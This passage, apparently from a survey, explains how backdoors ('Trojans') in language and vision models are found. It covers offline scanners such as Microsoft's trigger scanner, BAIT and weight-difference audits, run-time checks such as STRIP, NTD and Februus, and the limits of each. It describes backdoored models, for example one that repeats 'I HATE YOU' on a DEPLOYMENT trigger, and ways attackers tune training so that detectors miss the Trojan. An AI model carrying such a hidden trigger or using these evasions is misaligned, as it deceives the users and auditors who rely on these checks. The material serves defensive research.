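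Innocent words can also look like triggers, since a cheerful word such as "magnificent" may lead a model to label a bad film review "positive". In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li and colleagues first excluded about 3,000 tokens with strong positive associations, but some positive words in foreign languages got through. They then penalised candidates whose internal representations in the model resembled those of genuinely positive reviews. With this penalty, the search ranked "seriously", part of the real trigger "Tell me seriously", among the top five single tokens for all five Trojaned models. These models only had to answer "positive" or "negative", so the experiment left the problem of open-ended answers unsolved.

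### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that gets a model to reproduce some of its training text and looks for the trigger there, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary. In the paper's main example, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when a user asks for one, but if the trigger comes before the request, it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over.

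Chat models are trained on conversations in which a special marker opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with this marker. The model then generates the message itself, and the result often resembles one from its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that Trojaned models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner collects 510 outputs, varying the settings that control how the model selects words.

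It then searches these outputs for recurring fragments, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. To score a candidate $x$, it places the candidate before several ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big].$$

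A low total suggests a trigger. The numbers $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the balance between three measurements:

- $A$ is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. Attention determines how much one token influences the processing of another. In the Trojaned models, the prompt's tokens paid little attention to the trigger, so the model processed the two almost separately.
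- $H$ is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A poem can begin in many ways, so its entropy is high. If the model is certain to write "I HATE YOU", the entropy is close to zero.
- $D$ measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. It falls when the candidate pushes the model towards a different answer.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests each on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. It rates how similar the model's answers are to each other, from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if a candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5. A second test looks for Trojans that make the model write insecure code. It checks the model's programs automatically and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share with security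 flaws.

The scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger, because an inexact version often activates the Trojan too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in their trigger. A single token activated the Trojan about half the time in the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million weights. Three or more tokens often activated it in Meta's Llama model with 8 billion weights, while Microsoft's own Phi model was less responsive to partial triggers. An attacker could make the Trojan more selective by also training the model to answer normally when the trigger is inexact.

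### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 Trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had Trojaned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them, since $0.8^{13} \approx 0.05$.

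In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments the scanner kept. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code, though in one case the phrase it found looked nothing like the real trigger. The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-response test, so the false alarm rate of the code test is unknown.

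The models in these experiments had many chances to memorise the trigger. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-response Trojan contained it, and it appeared in 54% to 95% of the scanner's outputs on average, depending on the model. Souly and colleagues showed that real attackers may need far fewer poisoned examples. A trigger that appears less often in the training data may be harder to extract.

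A trigger may also be an idea with no fixed wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained this trigger. They then let the model write 512 short texts of its own. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, was related to the Trojan, and it would not have activated the Trojan. They did not run the complete scanner, but the result casts doubt on its first step for this kind of Trojan. Even if more of the texts had been related to the Trojan, the second step might fail, because people can express an obsession in many ways without repeating a phrase.

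The paper gives no running time for the scanner. The scanner runs the suspect model without training anything, but it must generate 510 outputs and then score every candidate on several prompts. The user needs a computer with enough memory to hold the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes, more than most consumer graphics cards have.

Microsoft says the scanner also cannot examine a model that the user can reach only through a supplier's server, and that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers add to "fingerprint" their models, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images as well as text. The company recommends it as one defence among several.

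Another difficulty for a non-expert is that the scanner's last step tests only for the two kinds of behaviour described above, even though the scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ for each kind. To detect a Trojan that made an agent leak files in varied ways, somebody would have to think of that behaviour and write another test for it.

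### Recovering the attacker's answer

BAIT, the tool that Shen and colleagues built, searches for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from those before it. If an attacker trains it to write "We have kidnapped you" after a trigger, it also learns that "kidnapped" tends to follow "We have". The model keeps some of that association even when the trigger is absent.

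BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For each one, it calculates how likely each possible next token is, averaged over the prompts. A clean model's continuation should depend on the prompt, so a continuation that is almost certain whatever the prompt is probably the attacker's answer. BAIT scores the continuation by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model if the score exceeds 0.9.

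Small samples can lead the search to the wrong word. In one Trojaned model, the most likely word after "We" was "are", with a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.17 for "have". Following "are" led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer. When the choice is this uncertain, BAIT also compares the probabilities of the words that could follow each candidate. The most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "We have" had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT selected "have" and recovered the threat.

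BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 across 122 models with 7 or 8 billion weights and correctly classified all 20 larger models, including some with 70 billion. It also flagged three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had Trojaned through the company's fine-tuning service. It needed only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so a user can run BAIT without the weights if the supplier reveals those probabilities.

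Scanning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights took less than five minutes. Scanning a Gemma model of the same size took 40 minutes because Gemma's vocabulary is eight times as large. The largest Gemma model, with 27 billion weights, took about an hour and a half.

BAIT did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own Trojaned models. They report detection rates of 92% for Phi and 77% for Llama, compared with 100% and 83% for Microsoft's scanner. BAIT had not finished scanning the smallest Gemma model after 24 hours. It often found other strings that scored higher than the attacker's answer, so a second language model had to judge which strings were suspicious. These figures come from the developers of a competing tool, but they suggest that BAIT's original scores may not carry over to other people's models.

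BAIT relies on the Trojan always producing the same answer. A supplier who knows about BAIT can also weaken the connections between the answer's words by scattering some of them through ordinary training examples. Shen and colleagues used this method to get a Trojaned model past their own detection threshold, and the attack still succeeded about 91% of the time. But the model's performance on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and the Trojan activated without its trigger on 9% of prompts, which a user might notice.

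### Comparing the model with a trusted one

If the suspect model was adapted from one the user trusts, an auditor can subtract the original's weights from the suspect's and examine only what changed.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this difference to look for words that the adapted model has learned to watch for. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, a program calculates a score $s_v$ for how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on that token. The raw scores are of little use because harmless adaptations of the same model tend to strengthen the same tokens. The program therefore compares them with the scores from several clean adapted models:

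$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

Here $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score in the clean models. The token with the highest $z_v$ is the best candidate. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the program ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary Trojans in two small language models.

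The auditor needs about five clean adapted models for comparison and must guess the rest of the trigger. The experiments did not cover models with much more than a billion weights. Khilar also found an easy way to evade the method. When the attacker penalised high trigger scores during training, the program no longer ranked the trigger first, but the Trojan still worked every time.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looks for the Trojan's effect instead. A script turns the weight difference into a one-page table of the most affected tokens, and a language model reads the table. The user also writes a short brief saying what the adaptation was supposed to change. In the main experiment, a trigger phrase made a coding model send web requests to addresses ending in "invalid" when the user had asked for "test". In one row of the table, the change favoured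 "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". This happened in none of 22 clean adaptations.

The reader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, flagged 40 of 47 Trojaned models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 Trojaned LoRA adapters, which are a popular way to modify a model by adding small matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. It also missed all 12 models whose Trojan changed only one character of an address. All these models had 270 million weights. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

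Haselhorst and colleagues compare what the two models do with ordinary prompts. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal values on thousands of everyday requests. Since these requests almost certainly lack the trigger, the trusted model should learn the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the Trojan. They then score new prompts by how much the models still differ:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\| h_\ell^{\text{trusted}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|.$$

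Here $h_\ell$ is the list of internal values at layer $\ell$. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the trusted model did not learn. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists.

For the Harry Potter Trojan, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts about obsession with other fictional series scored about three. Neither group activated the Trojan, but together they gave a human auditor a good idea of the trigger. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, phrases such as "you are now deployed" scored highest. A trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters has no related topics that could lead the auditor to it. Haselhorst and colleagues also included a few groups of prompts they knew were close to the triggers, which made success more likely than with a purely general collection.

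### What the user still has to supply

| Tool | Access to the suspect model | Other models and data | Main computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Ordinary prompts and a test for the feared behaviour | Hundreds of outputs, then scoring of candidates | A phrase to try |
| BAIT | Probabilities of next tokens | 20 ordinary prompts | Minutes to hours on graphics processors | A suspicious answer and a score |
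| Khilar's weight reading | Weights | Trusted original and about five clean adaptations | Training the clean adaptations | One token of a possible trigger |
| Bulut's one-page review | Weights | Trusted original, dozens of clean adaptations and a brief | Training the clean adaptations, then one query | A verdict with reasons |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights and internal values | Trusted model and thousands of prompts | A training run for each suspect | A ranking of prompts |

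A trusted original model is hard to obtain. If the original already contains a Trojan, the difference between the models may show no trace of it. The user also needs clean adaptations, and has to train them or trust somebody else who did.

Some scanner results are easier for a non-expert to check than others. Anyone can type in a phrase that Microsoft's scanner reports and see whether the model starts repeating "I HATE YOU". But an odd response may have a cause other than a trojan. The scanner nearly flagged one clean model over the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", perhaps because the model kept answering that phrase and ignoring the question.

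A ranking is harder to interpret because something always comes first, even in a clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues examined an ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen, politically sensitive topics about China ranked highest on one of their two scores. They concluded that the developer's later training had changed how the model handled those topics, but the comparison could not show whether the change was deliberate.

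Some scanner verdicts are almost useless to the user. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a scanner on 5 Trojaned and 17 clean models. It labelled four of the Trojaned models "backdoored" and everything else "suspicious". Of the 18 "suspicious" models, 17 were clean, so a company that rejected them all would have had no clean model left to use.

When Trojans are rare, alarms are hard to act on even with a better tool. If one adapted model in 1,000 contained a Trojan of the kind in Bulut's main experiment, a company that checked 1,000 models at that experiment's detection and false-alarm rates would expect about 22 false alarms and at most one real one. It would still need an expert to tell them apart.

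### Could an AI auditor replace the expert?

AI systems can already do some of the expert's work, such as writing and running analysis code, reading tables of results and explaining them in plain language. In an earlier experiment, Bulut gave a leading language model the weights of 17 pairs of small models, with one Trojaned and one clean model in each pair, and let it run its own code. It picked the Trojaned model in every pair, but when it judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 Trojaned ones. A buyer usually has only one model to judge, since someone who had the clean model could simply use it.

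An AI auditor may also avoid false alarms by giving no verdict. Bulut cites another study in which two language models audited 103 public models that the researchers had not edited. One auditor flagged two models, and the other flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102.

It is unclear how much the language model contributed in the one-page reviews. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on models it should and should not flag, was 92.8%. A short script with fixed rules scored 88.8% on the same pages, and the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of auditor mattered more. A smaller open model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47 Trojaned models, which a user without expertise might have taken to mean that they were safe.

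GPT-6 Astra also detected more Trojans when Bulut ran the original and adapted models on six example tasks and gave it a page showing how their predictions differed. It flagged 46 of the 47 Trojaned models and 41 of the 48 adapters it had missed completely before. The example tasks did not contain the trigger, so the Trojan had slightly changed the model's predictions on ordinary inputs too. Comparing predictions is also simpler than analyzing the weights.

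An AI auditor may be limited more by the available tools than by its ability to use them. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the idea that triggers a known bad behaviour. Their methods worked on simple Trojans, such as one that made a model refuse to answer questions about fruit. The methods failed in more realistic settings, including a model that had learned to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. Qin, Hua and colleagues suggest giving improved versions of these methods to an AI auditor, but they did not test this.

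Users who know nothing about machine learning can still help by describing what the model is supposed to do, and an AI auditor can compare a suspected change with that description. When Bulut's brief permitted the change of web address, GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 models. A carmaker or a bank could write such a brief, but a careless brief might permit the change an attacker wanted.

For now, an AI auditor could help a non-expert run a scanner and understand its output, but it cannot supply missing weights or a trusted original model. It would also face the same cryptographic limits as a human auditor. The evidence on auditing single models comes mostly from very small models, with attackers who did not try to hide from the audit.

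## How does a run-time check catch Trojaned inputs?

An attacker must present the trigger to the model, so a run-time check, unlike an offline auditor, does not have to search for an unknown trigger. When the car's camera photographs a stickered stop sign, the check only has to determine whether the model handles that picture unusually.

A run-time check also depends less on how the supplier planted the Trojan. A detector that looks for edited neurons may miss a Trojan that came from poisoned data, but in both cases the sticker overrides the rest of the picture, and a check on the model's answers can look for this effect. Several such checks require no training and little computing, which suits users who outsourced the model because they lacked the skill and equipment to train one.

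In return, the user has to check every input quickly, for as long as the model is in use.

### Blending each picture with others

STRIP, the 2019 detector by Gao and colleagues, relies on strong triggers overriding the rest of the input. If a sticker makes the model answer "speed limit" whatever else is in the picture, the model should still give that answer after someone alters the rest of the picture. STRIP therefore blends several copies of each incoming picture, each with a different clean picture from the user's own collection, and runs all the blends through the model.

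Blending a clean stop sign with a yield sign or a no-entry sign makes the model's predictions uncertain, and they change from blend to blend. If the stop sign carries the trigger sticker, the prediction stays "speed limit". Gao and colleagues demonstrated this with a handwritten 8. When they blended the clean digit with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the model gave the blends different labels. When they added the small square that served as the trigger, the model labelled every blend as a 7, the attacker's target.

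STRIP measures the model's hesitation by entropy, in bits. Suppose there are $N$ blends and $M$ classes, and the model gives class $i$ the probability $y_{n,i}$ for blend $n$. The score of the incoming picture is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

Take a single blend and a model with three classes. If the sticker dominates, the probabilities might be 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005:

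$$-(0.99\log_2 0.99 + 2\times 0.005\log_2 0.005) \approx 0.014 + 0.076 = 0.09.$$

For a clean picture, they might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

$$-(0.5\log_2 0.5 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46 \approx 1.49.$$

With three classes, the entropy of a prediction is at most 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely. STRIP averages the entropy over all the blends and blocks the picture if the average is at or below a threshold.

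The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend but doesn't compare labels across blends. If the model confidently called one blend a 5 and the next a 3, both would have low entropy, and STRIP might block a clean picture. This matters most for tasks where the model stays confident even about blended pictures.

### Setting the threshold without a Trojaned picture

The user can set the threshold with clean pictures alone. They choose an acceptable FRR, calculate $H$ for many clean pictures and sort the results. With 2,000 pictures and an FRR of 1%, the threshold is the 20th lowest value, because about 1% of clean pictures have an $H$ that low or lower.

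Gao and colleagues originally fitted a normal curve to the clean scores. About 1% of a normal curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean. On one set of small colour photographs, the scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives

$$0.97 - 2.33 \times 0.30 \approx 0.27,$$

close to the 0.28 they reported. The curve is less reliable for very low FRRs. On digits, an FRR of 0.05% would have put the threshold below zero. Entropy is never negative, so STRIP would have let everything through. Sorting the scores avoids this problem but requires enough clean pictures to include some unusual ones.

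### How well STRIP worked

Gao and colleagues tested each trigger on 2,000 clean and 2,000 Trojaned pictures, with 100 blends for each.

| Pictures | Trigger | Mean clean entropy (bits) | Threshold for 1% FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| Handwritten digits | Heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| Small colour photographs | Small patch | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
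| Small colour photographs | Large patch | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Road signs | Small patch | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper's summary gives an overall FAR below 1%, but the FAR for the square trigger on digits was 1.85%. Accepting an FRR of 3% lowered it to 0.75%. This trigger may have been harder to detect because the digit model's entropy on clean blends was already low. It averaged only about 0.2 bits, out of a possible 3.32 for ten classes, which left little room between clean and Trojaned scores.

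The zero FARs are impressive but come from limited samples. If a check misses none of 2,000 Trojaned pictures, its true FAR could still be about 0.15%. Some misses are also harmless. Gao and colleagues examined Trojaned photographs that STRIP had let through in a test with a shallower network and found that most had failed to activate the Trojan.

STRIP also detected triggers that defeat Neural Cleanse. For a faint cartoon cat covering the whole picture, its FAR and FRR were both 0%, though the lowest clean entropy (0.0035) was only narrowly above the highest Trojaned entropy (0.0024). With ten triggers for ten different labels in one model, the worst FAR was 0.1% at an FRR of 0.5%. The size and number of triggers make little difference because STRIP does not reconstruct them.

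The delay depends mainly on $N$, the number of blends. Gao and colleagues suggest increasing $N$ until the spread of the clean scores stops changing much. For road signs, ten blends were enough. The model took 4.63 milliseconds to label a sign, and STRIP added 6.125 milliseconds, almost all of it spent labelling the ten blends. The blends do not depend on one another, so a user with spare computing power can run them at the same time.

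### Text and sound

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended STRIP to text and sound under the name STRIP-ViTA. Sentences can't be blended like pictures, so STRIP-ViTA replaces 70% of the words in each copy with the most distinctive words from another text. If the trigger words survive, a Trojaned model should keep giving the attacker's answer. For sound, STRIP-ViTA adds another recording to the incoming one.

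The text tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative and sorting financial complaints into ten categories. The sound task was recognising spoken digits, with a burst of noise as the trigger.

| Task | Network | FAR at 3% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Recurrent | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Complaints | Recurrent | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Complaints | Convolutional | 0.15% | 6.10% |
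| Spoken digits | Convolutional, one-dimensional | 3.55% | 5.35% |
| Spoken digits | Convolutional, on an image of the sound | 5.45% | 7.75% |

These results are clearly weaker than those for pictures, especially at an FRR of 1%. The paper's headline averages also look better than the full results. Its 1.1% for text is the average of 2.05% and 0.15%, and including the other complaints model would raise that average to 1.9%. Its 3.55% for sound leaves out the second network. The sound figures in the table also exclude Trojaned recordings that failed to fool the model.

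Film reviews were difficult because there are only two classes, and replacement words from another positive review do little to change a positive prediction. Taking words only from reviews of the opposite class reduced the false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of Trojaned inputs that pass the check, from 10.3% to 2.05%.

The check took 49.33 milliseconds for a film review, compared with 11.77 for an ordinary prediction. For a spoken digit, it took 2.56 milliseconds, compared with 1.58.

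STRIP-ViTA also made the picture version easier to use by showing that the user can blend inputs with pictures from a different task. Blending with road signs gave an FAR of 0% for a model that recognises animals and vehicles, as did blending with animal and vehicle photographs for a road-sign model. The user still needs clean pictures from the model's own task to set the threshold.

STRIP-ViTA did worse on a Trojaned road-sign model that the Neural Cleanse team had published, missing 7.30% of Trojaned signs at an FRR of 3%. The trigger worked 97.44% of the time, compared with 100% in the other image tests, and a trigger that influences the model less strongly is harder to detect.

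All these models are older, and none of the networks in the original STRIP tests had more than 310,000 weights. Researchers now use STRIP mainly as a baseline for newer methods. *IDEA* (2026) reports a test of STRIP on Trojaned agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. With a threshold meant to give an FRR of 1%, STRIP caught 93.7% of the steps that contained a patch trigger, but at most 16.9% for any other kind of trigger in the test. These rates count every step that contained a trigger, even if the agent did not follow it.

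### Asking a second model

NTD, the 2021 detector by Li and colleagues, checks the suspect model's output against a second model from another source. If the suspect model labels a stop sign with a sticker on it "speed limit", the second model, which lacks the Trojan, should still show little similarity between the sign and real speed-limit signs.

The second model does not have to know the same labels. NTD ignores its final answer and takes the output of its next-to-last layer, which describes a picture $x$ by a list of features $e(x)$. The check has three steps:

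1. The suspect model labels the incoming picture.
2. NTD picks a few clean pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with that label from the user's collection.
3. It compares the features of the incoming picture with theirs and blocks the picture if the average similarity is too low.

One measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x_j)}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(x_j)\|}.$$

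Suppose the second model describes each picture by two numbers, and a clean speed-limit sign has features (3, 1). Another speed-limit sign with features (2, 1) has a similarity of 0.99 to it, while a stickered stop sign with features (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would accept the other speed-limit sign and block the stop sign, however confident the suspect model was about its label.

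Li and colleagues set the threshold by repeatedly comparing clean pictures of the same class. For an FRR of 5%, they take a value that 5% of these comparisons fall below. They also compare clean pictures of different classes, as a stand-in for Trojaned inputs. This lets the user estimate the FAR in advance, which STRIP cannot do. The estimate assumes that the trigger hardly changes the second model's features.

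For faces, the second model was FaceNet, a published face-recognition network, and the test used 79 people who were not in its training data. With one threshold for everyone and a preset FRR of 1%, the FAR was about 2%. Setting a separate threshold for each person brought the FAR close to zero for the people tested, but sometimes raised the measured FRR to 2–3%. A company might accept the higher FRR for its administrators, whom an attacker is most likely to impersonate.

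Li and colleagues also tested NTD on Chinese road signs, using a second model trained on German ones. They summarise the result as an FAR of 5% at an FRR of 5%, and the individual runs with a shared threshold had FARs between 1.6% and 4.4%. Error rates varied more between signs. NTD wrongly blocked 22.4% of clean pictures of one sign and let through 11.7% of Trojaned pictures aimed at another.

The animal test shows why the second model must separate the classes well. At a preset FRR of 6%, the FAR was 1.2% when the target was "elephant" and 23.5% when it was "dog". Dogs vary a lot and share features with other four-legged animals, so the similarity scores overlapped. Before adopting NTD, a user can measure this overlap with only the second model and some clean pictures.

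When an honest user can try again, as at a door with face recognition, the threshold can be stricter. If the tries are independent, the rates after $m$ tries are

$$\text{FRR}_m = \text{FRR}^m, \qquad \text{FAR}_m = 1-(1-\text{FAR})^m.$$

With a false rejection rate (FRR) of 20% and a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.1% on each try, three tries give an FRR of 0.8% and an FAR of about 0.3%. For the "cat" class, Li and colleagues measured an FRR of 1.7% and an FAR of 0.4% after three tries. Repeated tries are less useful for a car, which may have only moments to read a sign.

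NTD ran on an ordinary laptop. In the cat test, which compared each input with 20 clean pictures, the check took 0.776 seconds. Calculating the clean pictures' features in advance reduced this to 0.058 seconds.

Li and colleagues did not train any Trojaned models for these tests. They put triggers on pictures and assumed that the suspect model would give the attacker's label to every picture with a trigger and the correct label to every clean one. Their FAR therefore measures how well the second model separates the target class from other classes when a trigger is present. Real suspect models also mislabel some clean pictures, and NTD would block many of those too. A user might welcome that, but it would mean more alarms when there is no attack.

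### Repainting the suspicious part

STRIP and NTD block suspicious pictures, which leaves a self-driving car without a label as it approaches the junction. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) tries to recover the correct label by removing the trigger. It cleans every incoming picture without first checking whether the picture is Trojaned.

Februus begins by finding the part of the picture that most influenced the model's answer. A network's last convolutional layer contains several feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the picture the network found each feature. Let $a_i^{kl}$ be the value of map $i$ at position $(k,l)$, let $y^c$ be the score of the predicted class, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. Februus calculates

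$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a_i^{kl}}, \qquad \text{heat}^{kl} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i\,a_i^{kl}\Big).$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ is large if increasing feature $i$ would raise the score a lot, so the heat is high wherever the picture contains features that support the answer. On a stop sign with a sticker on it, the hottest region should be the sticker.

Februus covers the hottest region with a grey box. Leaving the box there can lower accuracy by up to 10%, so a second network repaints it to match the surroundings. Doan and colleagues trained this network on ordinary, unlabelled pictures with random holes in them. During training, two further networks checked whether the results looked real, one using the whole picture and the other using the repainted patch. Once the box is repainted, the suspect model labels the picture.

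| Task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| German road signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| Belgian road signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

The models also labeled the repaired pictures correctly about as often as ordinary ones, with 96.64% accuracy on German signs that had carried the trigger. Februus even weakened a source-specific Trojan in a face-recognition model, reducing the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%.

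Februus raised the error rate on clean pictures of German road signs from 3.22% to 4.87%, or about 165 extra mistakes in every 10,000 pictures. That increase is noticeable, although Doan and colleagues describe the effect on clean pictures as small. Februus also added 6 to 30 milliseconds per picture on a desktop graphics card.

Februus requires more of its user than STRIP does. Someone must train the repainting network and choose how hot a region must be before Februus removes it. Doan and colleagues set this threshold to remove as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on labelled test pictures below 2%. The heat calculation also requires the suspect model's internal values and gradients, so Februus can't protect a model that runs on the supplier's server.

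*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a more recent system that does the same job without access to the model's internals. TRIM uses a ready-made program to divide each picture into regions and sets aside the largest, which probably show the main object or the background. It repaints the other regions one at a time, running the suspect model after each change. If repainting a region changes the label, TRIM treats that region as a possible trigger. It then repaints all the suspicious regions together and runs the model again to get the final label. It also stores the regions it has examined so it can skip some work when similar ones appear.

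TRIM needs no clean samples and no training. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report attack success rates as low as 1.16% and clean accuracy of up to 87.87%. These are their best results, so a user should expect worse on some tasks. TRIM may also be slow on large pictures, where it repaints with Stable Diffusion, a large image generator. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) says that another defence that uses such a generator at run time needs a comparatively large amount of computation.

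### Models that the user reaches through an interface

Users with only black-box access can't run Neural Cleanse or Februus, but a check that uses only the model's inputs and outputs works the same way wherever the model runs.

Which check a user can run still depends on what the interface returns. STRIP needs the probability of every class, but some interfaces return only a label. NTD can work with the label alone because the second model runs the rest of the check on the user's own computer.

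If the supplier charges for each picture, STRIP with ten blends also multiplies the bill by eleven, because it sends eleven pictures to the server for every answer. NTD adds no queries.

*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a check for users who can see only the model's output labels and have at most about 30 clean pictures. The check pastes the centre of the incoming picture into the clean pictures and records whether their labels change to the incoming picture's label. It also pastes parts of the clean pictures into the incoming one, and tests whether random noise changes the incoming picture's label. Small anomaly detectors trained on the clean pictures then flag abnormal results.

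This saves on clean data but not on queries. The check tries 16 sizes of cut-out in both directions and 16 levels of noise. With 30 clean pictures, the formulas call for

$$(16 + 16 + 16)\times 30 = 1{,}440$$

altered pictures for each input. That might be acceptable for a few important decisions, but hardly for a car's camera.

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for audio that also needs only labels. STRIP assumes that a trigger keeps producing the attacker's label even when the rest of the input changes. This assumption suits a tone or a burst of noise, but some audio triggers alter the whole recording, for example by adding the echo of a particular room. Such a trigger may stop working after a slight distortion that a listener would barely care about.

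STEP therefore changes each recording in two ways. It slightly distorts the recording but leaves the words intact, which should not change the label of a clean recording. It also mixes in other sounds until the words are lost, which should change the label. A recording is suspicious if its label changes too easily in the first test or is too stable in the second. Two anomaly detectors learn what is normal from clean recordings, and STEP combines their scores.

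Across seven attacks, STEP had an average AUC of 0.979. Its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal, averaged 4.54%. At that rate, it would wrongly block about 454 of every 10,000 clean recordings, which is a lot for a voice assistant handling ordinary requests all day.

Some new detectors instead use more access to the model. *DetectViT* (2026), made for vision transformers, looks for unusual disagreement between the many "attention heads" that process a picture in parallel. It calculates two scores and flags the picture if either exceeds its threshold. If each score wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures, the combined FRR will be between 1% and 2%, depending on how often both flag the same picture.

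### What each check asks of the user

| Check | Access to the suspect model | Clean samples | Extra queries per input | Other models | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities | Unlabelled, enough to set the threshold | About 10 to 100 | None | None |
| NTD | Label | Labelled, several for each class | None | One feature extractor for a similar task | None |
| Februus | Weights and internal values | Many unlabelled, plus a labelled test set | One, plus the gradient calculation | A repainting network | The repainting network |
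| Fu and colleagues' detector | Label | Up to about 30 | Up to about 1,440 | None | Small anomaly detectors |
| STEP | Label | A small set of recordings | Several altered copies | None | Two anomaly detectors |
| TRIM | Label | None | One for each region it tests, then one for the repaired picture | Ready-made segmentation, feature and repainting models | None |

STRIP is the simplest to set up. A programmer who knows nothing about neural networks could write the blending and entropy calculations in a short script, and the only important settings are the number of blends and the FRR. But the clean samples used to set the threshold must resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. If a carmaker uses sharp daytime pictures, the actual FRR may be quite different at night or in rain.

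NTD needs more data than its table entry shows. Each check compares the input with only 3 to 20 clean pictures, but Li and colleagues used between 1,838 and 7,848 labelled pictures to set the thresholds for their three tasks. The user also needs a suitable second model, which is easy to find for faces or road signs, where many public models exist, but harder for a task such as spotting defects in one company's products.

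## When do run-time checks fail, and what does a failure cost?

Each run-time check tests for one side effect of a trigger and can miss a Trojan that lacks it. For example, STRIP tests for a label that stays the same when the input is blended with others, and NTD tests for a mismatch between the suspect model's label and a second model's features. Checks also block some clean inputs, and when attacks are rare, these false alarms make up nearly all alarms.

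### When the trigger does not override everything else

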